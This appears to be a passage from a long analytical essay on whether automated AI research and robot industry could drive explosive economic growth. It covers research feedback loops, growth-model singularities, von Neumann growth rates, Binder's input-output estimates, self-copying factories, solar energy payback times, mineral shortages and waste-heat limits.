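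With a superintelligent agent, no research tasks are left to automate, but research still needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If experiments and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. The one study Cunningham and colleagues cite on how well more researchers can make up for fewer chips was inconclusive.

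They also describe growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that process drops to zero, total cost only halves. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. Code that already gets half the possible performance out of a chip can become at most twice as fast.

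### Evidence that the loop is running

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from public information that all the pieces are in place to automate the engineering side of AI development. In his view, whether AI will also supply original research ideas depends on scaling trends continuing.

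Cunningham and colleagues tried to quantify the loop, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. The loop can therefore keep accelerating if each new point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

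Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but a loop at 60% of the threshold still has a large effect. If more chips or researchers bring 1% of progress, the loop adds 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. They also think the loop has been getting stronger.

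These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a self-sustaining loop. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but another cited estimate is ten times. Using ten in the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. But effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

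The 9% is shaky too, because it rests on what AI workers report about their own productivity. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's figure for its Claude Mythos Preview model was roughly 4 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. An engineer who works four times as fast may still wait as long for an experiment to finish.

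The loop through the wider economy looks weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate for some time without world output accelerating too. This could happen if AI became very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, including improving algorithms, but not much better at the rest of the economy's work.

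Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a judgement of about 50% for the chance that, once AI research is fully automated, software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. It gives 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The software figure is about what we would expect if β is close to 1, because a small error in estimating β could then change the predicted outcome. The hardware term in the condition above would suggest a figure well over 65% for chip technology, but it relies on chip research staying as productive as in the past.

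### Infinite output at a finite date

A singularity in a growth model marks a date by which the model must have stopped describing reality. Physicists treat singularities in their own models the same way, and Ord doubts that anyone who works on intelligence explosions expects a literal infinity. A hyperbolic formula could still be useful before that date, because it might fit only a few years and still cover a millionfold increase in capability.

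Ord identifies one likely cause of the breakdown. The equation dS/dt = S^(1−β) assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but in reality a person or machine must first train a new model or build a new chip. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so no singularity occurs.

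Growth can still be extremely fast. With β at −1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. If improvements instead arrive once a year, each raising S by S², S goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and then to about 3.3 million in the fifth year.

An example from Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, shows the effect of a minimum generation time. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. If instead no doubling can take less than a month, because a factory needs that long to make new chips, computers are only 64 times as fast after four years as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every month, and a year later it is about 260,000 times the original.

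Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that organises its work, take seconds but probably run out of improvements quickly. Developing better training methods takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore expects the growth rate to climb from its human-driven level to a much higher machine-driven one, stay there for a while, and then fall as technology nears its limits. On this view, the six-year singularity of Davidson and colleagues is better read as the date when delays the model omits would start to control growth.

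Sometimes the infinity comes only from the choice of measure. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between failures goes to infinity as its reliability approaches 100%, so a chart of that time would show a singularity. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and a chart of reliability would just show that the system had stopped making mistakes.

Measurements taken along the way cannot show which path an economy is on. Ord shows that growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after never leads to a singularity if the pattern continues, even though it looks hyperbolic. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has reached. The 15% threshold of Cunningham and colleagues has the same limitation, since a loop could pass it this year and fall back below it later.

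### Technological maturity

Technological maturity is the state in which an agent knows every useful design that physics permits. A growth model can include this limit simply by multiplying the growth rate by (1 − S/S*), where S* is the highest possible level of S. When S is far below S*, this factor is close to 1 and makes little difference. As S approaches S*, improvement slows, and at S* it stops, however many researchers the agent employs.

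The faster technology improves, the sooner it reaches its limits. If the best possible computer is a million times better than today's, it is about 20 doublings away. At one doubling a month, research on computers would be finished in under two years. Some technologies have much less room to improve. A solar panel that turns a quarter of the sunlight it receives into electricity can't become even four times as efficient.

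An agent that reaches maturity may still fall short of the limits of intelligence. Ord notes that AI might stall earlier, for example at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and that an intelligence using a whole galaxy might surpass one confined to a single star. An agent with unlimited engineering ability wouldn't be stuck with a poor kind of chip, but it could still be limited by the number of stars available to it.

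Even a perfect reasoner would need observations, since it could not work out by thought alone how much iron a particular asteroid contains. A mature agent would therefore continue to survey and experiment. This differs from inventing because a better design improves every machine of its kind, whereas a survey of one asteroid mainly helps the agent mine that asteroid. The agent would need more of this local knowledge as its territory grew, just as it would need more machines.

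At maturity, the software, hardware and general research terms drop out of the condition for accelerating growth, leaving only f_Y, which equals 1 under full automation. The economy then follows the AK model again until the agent runs short of something it cannot make more of.

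## How fast machines can make more machines

An agent that has nothing left to invent can grow only as fast as its machines can make more machines. The AK model represents that speed with a single number, A, the yearly output of a unit of capital. But capital consists of many different goods, and making each one depends on several industries. A lathe, for example, requires a mine, a power station, a steelworks and a foundry. To estimate A, we need to know how much each industry uses of every other industry's output.

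### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In a paper published in German in 1937 and in English in 1945, as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the answer. In his economy, goods come mainly from other goods, often in a circle, as when a coal mine needs steel and a steelworks needs coal. The model contains only processes, each of which turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that it does not distinguish between producers and consumers. Von Neumann assumed that labour and natural resources never run short, and that people reinvest everything beyond the necessities of life. These assumptions are strange for a human economy, but they suit a young robot economy with plenty of ore and sunlight.

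Consider an economy with two industries, one that makes generators and one that makes machine tools. An output of one generator a year requires half a generator and half a machine tool as equipment. An output of one machine tool a year requires half a generator and one machine tool. (Each unit can stand for a thousand, so halves are no problem.) As a matrix, with a row for each good and a column for each industry, the requirements are

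B = [0.5, 0.5; 0.5, 1.0]

Assume for now that nothing wears out and that neither industry uses up materials, so all output becomes new equipment. If both industries grow at the rate g, the new equipment they need each year equals g times what they already have. Output has to match that need:

x = gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of the two goods. For most lists, no single g works for both goods. The lists that do work are the eigenvectors of B, which B multiplies by a plain number, the eigenvalue, without changing their proportions. The larger eigenvalue of this matrix is 1.309, so the growth rate is 1/1.309, or 0.76 a year, and output doubles every 0.91 years. (The smaller eigenvalue would require a negative output of one good.)

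In the eigenvector, the industries produce 1.618 machine tools for every generator. To produce these amounts in a year, the two industries together hold 0.5 + 0.809 = 1.309 generators and 0.5 + 1.618 = 2.118 machine tools. A year's output of each good is 76% of its existing stock, so both stocks grow at the same rate. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which a set of industries can expand when all output goes back into production. Rates in this section are compounded continuously, so growth at 0.76 a year makes output 2.1 times as large after one year, and the 30% threshold for explosive growth corresponds to 0.26.

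Materials and wear reduce the growth rate. If M lists the materials that each industry uses up and W lists the equipment that wears out, the equation becomes x = Mx + Wx + gBx. Suppose each industry uses up 30% of its own output as material and 10% of all equipment wears out each year. The growth rate is then 0.7 × 0.76 − 0.1 = 0.43 a year, and output doubles in 1.6 years.

Von Neumann considered a harder case, in which there are more possible processes than goods and a planner has to use prices to choose among them. In the example, if a machine tool sells for 1.618 generators, both industries earn 76% a year on the value of their equipment, so the interest rate equals the growth rate. Suppose an engineer proposes another way to make machine tools, which needs one generator and half a machine tool for each unit of yearly output. At the old prices that equipment costs 1.81 generators instead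 of 2.12, so the new process would earn 89%. The planner should adopt it, and growth rises to 83% a year. Even a planner that owns everything and never trades would need such prices, at least as numbers in a calculation, to tell good processes from bad ones.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), filled in these matrices with real data in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumed full automation and no other new technology.

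Binder (2026) took the data for *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* mainly from the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder recounts that the economist Wassily Leontief, who developed such tables in the 1930s, used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Binder added about $7 trillion of public roads, waterworks and power utilities to $27 trillion of private capital, set household consumption to zero, and solved for the growth rate.

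If labour were free, the growth rate would be 0.61 a year. Machines that replace workers cost money, so Binder next estimated how much. A humanoid robot body contains much the same parts as a car, and he put its cost in mass production at $30,000. Working round the clock at the equivalent of $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Replacing workers also takes computing power to do their thinking. On the estimate of the brain's computing speed that Erdil and Besiroglu used, $425,000 of data centre capacity replaces about 130 workers. Including these costs lowers the growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56.

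The table adds his assumptions one at a time, for three ways of running the plants.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Today's hours | Round the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

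Longer hours help because the same steelworks makes more steel each year, which lowers every entry in B. They don't reduce the ore and coal needed for each tonne. Binder took the middle column from a census survey that asks factories how much they could produce in a national emergency. He expects a robot economy to fall between that column and the last one, since robots change tools faster than people do but furnaces still have to cool.

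He doubled the equipment that mines and wells require, to allow for poorer ore and the move away from fossil fuels. He also assumed that buildings take six months to enter service and equipment takes one month. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, a building that arrives six months after the spending on it ties up as many resources as 1.35 buildings that arrive immediately, because those resources could have grown by 35% in the meantime. The middle column gives a growth rate of 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years, assuming nothing is consumed.

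Erdil and Besiroglu left robot bodies out of their estimate, but on Binder's figures these slow growth very little. Robots and data centres together make up about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy. Even if both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at today's hours would be 0.33, which still passes the 30% test.

### Why an average capital ratio gives a lower rate

The AK example assumed that annual output equals one third of the capital stock, roughly the ratio in a rich country, and gave 28% growth with all output reinvested. Binder's 0.61 is about twice as high, even though it comes from the same kind of machines and the same methods.

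Suppose an economy has $300 of capital and produces $100 a year. Houses, shops, offices and hospitals account for $200 of the capital and $40 of the output. Mines, factories and power stations account for the other $100 of capital and $60 of output. In a model with one kind of capital, the economy grows in its present proportions, so two thirds of each year's investment goes to buildings that make no machines. An owner who builds only mines, factories and power stations earns 60 cents a year on each dollar invested instead of 33 cents.

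The fastest-growing mix of American industries does look very different from the present one:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The level of detail in the data has a similar effect. When Binder grouped the same industries into 71 sectors instead of 398, the free-labour rate fell from 0.61 to 0.57. An international data set with 45 sectors, which measures capital differently, gives 0.54 for the United States. Broad sectors combine activities that need little capital with others that need a lot, so the planner can no longer choose between them. The finest tables are less detailed than they look, though, because the government reports capital for only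 about 70 groups of industries, and Binder gave each of his 398 industries the average of its group.

Other countries give similar results. The rate lies between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France) in 16 of the 18 countries he examined. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits from factories elsewhere, and Britain, whose capital data he distrusts.

### Changing the recipes

These calculations replace workers with robots and leave every industry otherwise unchanged. Part 3 of Binder's series lets the planner change its methods, but only to existing or past ones. It starts from a rate of 0.68, with more detailed lags than before and no allowance for depletion.

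Much of what firms own and buy serves their human staff. Without people, a mining company needs no offices, payroll system or driver's cabs. Removing all this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88, and Binder is more confident of this gain than of any other in Part 3.

Building machines to last also becomes wasteful when growth is this fast. If an economy doubles every year, total output rises a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last thirty years, so the machine does nearly all its work when it is a negligible part of the capital stock. A planner should prefer a machine that takes fewer resources to build now, even if it wears out in five years.

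Once robots make labour cheap, old production methods also become attractive because they need less capital. For seventy years, American manufacturers have replaced workers with equipment. A steelworks of 1947 might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it uses less capital per tonne of steel. Binder found that the rate at which the American economy could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947. He then had a computer choose among the methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 goods that are similar enough to compare, which is von Neumann's problem of choosing among processes. With the other changes included, the growth rate reaches 1.7 to 1.8 a year. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

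At such speeds, lags start to matter more than productivity. If an owner reinvests everything and nothing wears out, the delay formula from the AK example becomes g = c e^(−gτ), where g is the yearly growth rate, c is the yearly output of a unit of equipment and τ is the lag in years. With a half-year lag, c of 1 gives growth of 0.70, c of 10 gives 2.65, and c of 100 gives only 5.7. When c is 1, doubling it raises growth more than halving the lag does. When c is 10, halving the lag raises growth from 2.65 to 3.83, while doubling c raises it only to 3.49.

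An agent with unlimited engineering ability would therefore try hard to shorten build times. Binder lists some delays that better organisation cannot remove, such as the time concrete takes to harden and furnace linings take to cure. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to produce. The agent could replace concrete with a material that sets faster, but each material and process it used would still require some minimum time.

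### Getting there from today's industries

No real economy has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and changing the mix takes time. Suppose a planner takes over the generator and machine-tool economy when the economy is making ten generators and one machine tool a year. The fastest-growing mix would have about sixteen machine tools for every ten generators. The planner can't turn a generator works into a tool works, so it sends every new machine tool to the tool industry, whose output then grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year. The economy reaches the fastest-growing mix after 2.8 years. Until then, generator output doesn't rise, and most of the new generators stand idle. After that, the output of both industries doubles every 0.91 years, so generator output takes 3.7 years to double for the first time.

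The planner's final aim makes little difference to this plan. Even if it wanted only to have as many generators as possible in twenty years, it should still build up the tool industry, hold the balanced mix for most of the period, and switch to generators near the end. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described this result in 1958. Economists call it the turnpike theorem, after the American toll roads, because on a long journey it is worth driving out of your way to reach the fast road and staying on it until you are close to your destination.

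The theorem makes it easier to predict what an agent with unknown goals would do. If it planned far enough ahead, it would begin by building much the same mines, foundries and machine works, whether it ultimately wanted telescopes, computers or houses.

In Part 2 of the series, Binder applied the theorem to the American economy, divided into 71 sectors, while keeping household consumption at or above its present level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries, because it already makes up a large part of the economy, which leaves less spare output to redirect towards it, and because power stations need a great deal of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats it as the best single measure of the economy's size.

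| Conditions | Energy output doubles after | Quadruples after |
|---|---|---|
| Today's hours, no lags | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Round the clock, no lags | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Round the clock, half-year lag, half of output saved | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

On the assumptions he finds most plausible, the first doubling takes about four years and the next about two. By the second doubling, the economy has nearly reached the fastest-growing mix.

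Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and the largest surplus is in housing, which is of little use for building factories. Saving more than about 70% of output doesn't help in these early years, because the machine-building industries can't absorb the extra resources.

An agent that started small would lose little time. In a simpler calculation, Binder imagined investors who divert a fixed fraction of national output each year into a separate robot economy that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13%, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if they divert 0.1%. Each halving of the contribution adds roughly one doubling time of the robot economy, which is only about a year at these growth rates.

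### Factories that copy themselves

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar speed with much simpler arithmetic in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and headsets. Better instructions would double each worker's output, better management would triple firms' output, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce, for a gain of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots take over physical work and build more robots. In the third, atomic-scale machines build almost anything. A superintelligent agent might start with few machines, so human workers could still be useful to it at first.

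Davidson and Hadshar estimated the initial speed of the robot stage by comparing what American factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar judge that running factories around the clock would outweigh the cost of robot labour, and that better management would reduce the time further, to about a year or less.

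They also considered how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year takes five months. But its price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If that cost is normally spread over ten years of production, and the number of robots has to double in one year, the builder must spend ten times as much on factories per robot. The same reasoning explains how Binder's robots can repay their cost in six weeks while his economy takes a year to double.

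Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience. Across the whole economy, costs have halved for roughly every three doublings of production. If robots followed that pattern and began with a doubling time of one year, nine doublings would take a little over five years. There would then be about 500 times as many robots, and the doubling time would be about six weeks. This is hyperbolic growth, so the pattern must end at some point. Davidson and Hadshar used the growth rates of living things to guess where. Rats in good conditions double their numbers in about six weeks, fruit flies in days and some bacteria in hours.

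Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones, and small machines could too. An engineer who commented on Part 3 estimated that a machine shop able to copy itself would double in about a year. Longer hours and shorter-lived tools would reduce that time, but making everything five times smaller would help most, bringing the doubling time to about five weeks. At a given speed, a cutter crosses a part one fifth as long in one fifth of the time. The part has 1/125 of the mass, but so does the machine that makes it, so the shop produces its own weight five times as fast. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule. The small machines could still produce full-sized goods by building larger machines at the end.

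Partial versions of a self-copying factory already exist. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese company FANUC has used robots to assemble other robots, day and night, since 2001. But the plant does not reproduce itself, because other firms make the steel, the chips and the building.

In 1980, a NASA summer study considered a factory that would do all of this on the Moon. A seed of about 100 tonnes would dig up lunar soil, refine it, shape parts and assemble a second factory in about a year. That is close to Binder's doubling time, but the lunar task is harder in one respect, because the seed would have to fit all the necessary processes into a single site, while Binder's industries are spread across a country that has every trade.

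The study's designers used "closure" to mean the share of its own parts that a factory can make, and they expected to send the most difficult parts, such as electronics, from Earth. Even a small gap would add up. If 4% of each factory's mass had to come from Earth, ten doublings would require about 4,000 tonnes of deliveries, forty times the mass of the original seed. Deliveries would then limit growth. In von Neumann's terms, the economy can't grow faster than its supply of a necessary good that none of its processes makes. Unlimited engineering would help a great deal, because closing the gap is largely a matter of design. The agent could choose motors and chips that a small site can make from local rock, even if they performed worse than the best on Earth.

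### Objections to the estimates

In an input-output table, recipes are fixed, so making twice as much steel takes exactly twice as much ore, coal and equipment. Real firms switch inputs when prices change. Assuming fixed recipes mostly makes estimates of the maximum growth rate too low, since a planner free to switch inputs can always keep the old recipe. The gains in Part 3 come from relaxing this assumption.

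The estimate would be too high if its broad categories hid a shortage. A reader of Part 1 argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year might be very hard, because the supply chain is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that extra production capacity can make up for long lead times. He conceded that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector and that he had not studied it in detail. The objection is strong for the first few years of growth. It is weaker for an agent that could design chips that are easier to make, although that agent would still have to build the new plants.

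The quality of the work varies between its parts. Binder says that he wrote the appendices with heavy help from Anthropic's Claude models and that they are less polished than the main text. In Part 3, the limits on how far each kind of equipment could become cheaper and less durable are Claude's engineering estimates, not based on measurements. Replacing them with Binder's more cautious setting lowers the highest combined rate from 1.84 to 1.69. The main results of Part 1 rest instead on government tables and on Binder's assumptions about robots and computing. He revised those assumptions in May 2026, which moderately lowered the modeled growth.

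Governments could also forbid the factories, and firms could be slow to build them. Binder answers that slow adoption only postpones the growth, and that some country would always be tempted to allow it. He adds that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could staff a twentyfold expansion. His reply on regulation depends on rivalry between governments, so it has little bearing on a world in which one authority controls all industry and the speed of growth would depend on what that authority wanted.

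Vasco Grilo accepts that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible, but writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that it gives very little information about how likely one is. This criticism is fair, because the analysis describes a maximum rate. Binder himself considers slow growth a reasonable forecast for anyone who doubts that full automation will happen. The objection has less force against claims about what a superintelligent agent could do, though input-output tables cannot show whether the agent would choose to grow at the maximum rate.

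The allowance for mining and fuel may be the weakest step in the calculation. Binder doubles the equipment in mines and wells, which lowers growth only from 0.79 to 0.70, and he intends this to cover replacing fossil fuels as well. But when he models an all-electric economy directly, using costs projected for 2030, growth before construction lags is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. Another reader of Part 1 objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable solar supply. Binder agreed and left the question of how to power such an economy to Part 4 of his series.

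## Energy, minerals and heat on Earth

Binder's Part 3 arrived at a doubling time of four to eight months using only production methods that American industry uses or has used. An agent with unlimited engineering ability would find better methods. But each kilogram of metal would still take a minimum amount of energy to produce, Earth would receive a fixed amount of sunlight, and every machine would give off heat. Growth on Earth could therefore be very fast, but only for a short time.

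### The minimum energy for a kilogram of metal

Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, the main ingredient of rust. Iron gives off energy when it rusts, and a smelter that turns the oxide back into metal must return at least as much. If a furnace could do it for less, its owner could make iron, let it rust, collect the difference and repeat, which would create energy from nothing. Chemists call the minimum the Gibbs free energy of the reaction. It is 6.6 megajoules (MJ) for a kilogram of iron and 29 MJ for a kilogram of aluminium, which holds oxygen more tightly. (One megajoule runs a one-kilowatt heater for about 17 minutes.)

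The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Perfect smelters would therefore produce at most about twice as much metal from the same energy. Getting closer to the minimum takes more equipment, such as extra stages that recover heat, so an owner who wants fast growth may prefer a simpler plant that wastes more energy.

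Copper leaves more room for improvement. Its ores contain sulphur, and burning the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal requires, so the theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero. In practice, a mine has to process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and crushing the rock takes far more energy than the chemistry does. Better ways of separating copper from rock could save much of that energy.

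### How payback time limits growth

The energy payback time of a power system is how long it takes to produce the energy that was needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 MJ to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. An owner who spends all of the output on new panels can add at most a tenth to the field each day. In general,

g ≤ 1/T

where g is the growth rate and T is the payback time. With a T of ten days, the field takes at least seven days to double (10 × ln 2), even if labour, land and machinery cost nothing. This is a looser limit than the von Neumann growth rate because it considers only one good and ignores everything else that might run short.

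In Part 4 of his series, Binder calculates a similar payback time for every American industry, counting how much of its own output an industry needs to expand. In an economy that runs on electricity from today's solar farms, power generation takes 1.6 years to pay back, while every other industry he lists takes about a month or less. The slow payback of solar farms limits the whole economy's growth rate to 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 for an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels.

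Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then hold growth back. To grow faster than that, the agent would have to improve the other industries as well as the power system.

### A solar power system that lasts one year

Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and most of their material helps them survive 25 years outdoors. Since durability is wasted in a fast-growing economy, Binder designed a system to last one year with as little material as possible.

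His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so well that half a thousandth of a millimetre is enough. Machines roll the film out across the ground and fasten it with steel staples.

Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 MJ. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film turns a quarter of that into electricity, and dirt, heat and wiring losses take a fifth of the electricity, which leaves 40 watts. At that rate, the film generates the energy used to make it in 1.2 days, or 1.7 days when cables and voltage converters are included.

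Factories also need power at night, and many will be far from the best sites. With batteries and 1,000 km of transmission lines, the payback time is 10.4 days. Electrical equipment accounts for nearly two thirds of the energy needed to build this system, batteries for a fifth, and the panels for only a sixth. The batteries turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let the iron rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but their main ingredient costs almost nothing. If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall to 3.4 days.

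The factories that make all this equipment take energy to build too. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for about 16 days before as much energy has passed through it as went into building it. Fast growth leaves little time to spread this cost, because the average age of equipment in an economy that grows at rate g is only 1/g. If a process adds d days to the payback time directly and its factory takes b days to break even, the full addition is d × (1 + gb). Binder adds up 36 such processes, which gives

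1/g = 10.4 + 154g

with g measured per day. The solution is 0.054 a day. Factories therefore raise the payback time from 10.4 to 18.7 days, and the power system takes at least 13 days to double.

Delays in processing materials and building factories lengthen this to 16 days. Refining copper takes about a week, most factories take two to three weeks to build, and a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning.

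### How reliable the estimate is

The sixteen-day limit applies only to the power system, and the rest of the economy may well grow more slowly. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up, but robots, vehicles and chips have longer supply chains, and he has not worked out their limits in the same way.

The design also depends on two technologies that nobody has yet shown can perform as required. The batteries use a catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale, and the film would have to survive a year of rain and sun. Even if a heavier film meant the panels took five times as much energy to make, the payback time, before counting factories, would rise only from 10.4 to about 17.5 days.

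The estimates for the factories are less certain, because Anthropic's Claude models sized most of them and estimated how long they would take to build. To check the result, Binder gave the factories as much capital as today's industries use, which raised the doubling time to 32 days. When he instead added up to twelve days of delay to every link in the supply chain, the doubling time ranged from about ten days to a month, depending on whether the system had storage and long transmission lines. The exact number of days is unreliable, but the doubling time is still a matter of weeks even if the estimates contain fairly large errors.

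Once growth stopped, short-lived equipment would not be a heavy burden either, because replacing the whole system every year would take about 3% of its output.

Nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, could speed up the power system only in some respects. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, but air and water deliver their raw materials already separated, whereas metal machines have to start with rock. Algae also can't produce electricity or send energy over long distances. A battery can't store more energy than its chemical bonds can hold, however small the machines that made it, and a thinner cable loses more power. Nanotechnology that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would therefore still take weeks to double. If it used all its power where the sunlight fell, the main limit would be the thickness of the panels, and Binder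 can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Which minerals run short first

The world uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillion watts) of power. Covering all land with Binder's film would supply about 6,000 TW. The table shows how many million tonnes of each of six elements his system would need at three sizes. Reserves are deposits worth mining now, and resources also include deposits that might become worth mining later.

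| Element | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW (all land) | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |

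Caesium and iodine run short before the system reaches 100 TW, only two or three doublings from today. The agent could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. It could probably design cells without caesium, since only the light-absorbing layers contain it. Tin reserves run out at around 500 TW.

Binder's figures suggest that known copper resources would run out when solar panels covered less than a third of the land. At 884 million tonnes of copper per 1,000 TW, this would happen at about 1,700 TW. Binder himself writes that copper would become scarce only after panels covered most of the land. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables once copper ran short.

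Mining does not destroy atoms, so a mineral shortage usually means that the remaining supply takes more energy to collect. Ordinary rock contains a few tens of grams of copper per tonne. An agent that had emptied the good deposits could still mine this rock, but it would have to process tens of thousands of tonnes for each tonne of copper, instead of about 200. With enough energy, it could cope with most of the shortages in the table.

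### How much heat Earth can lose

Energy itself is harder to replace. Earth absorbs about 121,000 TW of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times what people use today. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to reach that level, which would take about 290 years at 3% growth a year. It would take 15 years if energy use doubled every 1.2 years, as in Part 1 of Binder's series, and less than seven months if it doubled every 16 days.

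Long before then, waste heat becomes a problem. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. Radiation increases with the fourth power of temperature, measured in kelvins (K) from absolute zero. Using this rule, Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the warming from a given amount of waste heat:

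ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + q)^¼ − 1]

Here T₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 K or 15 °C, and q is waste heat divided by absorbed sunlight. If q is 1%, Earth's temperature rises by a factor of the fourth root of 1.01, or 1.0025, which is a warming of about 0.7 K. Producing that much waste heat would take about sixty times today's energy use. Today's waste heat warms Earth by about 0.01 K, far less than greenhouse gases do.

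The table applies the formula to energy from fuels such as those for nuclear fusion.

| Waste heat compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming | Energy use compared with today | Years to reach it at 3% growth | Years if energy use doubles every 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7 K | 60 times | 140 | 7 |
| 8.6% | 6 K | 520 times | 210 | 11 |
| 72% | 42 K | 4,400 times | 280 | 15 |
| 100% | 54 K | 6,100 times | 290 | 15 |
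| 181% | 85 K | 11,000 times | 310 | 16 |

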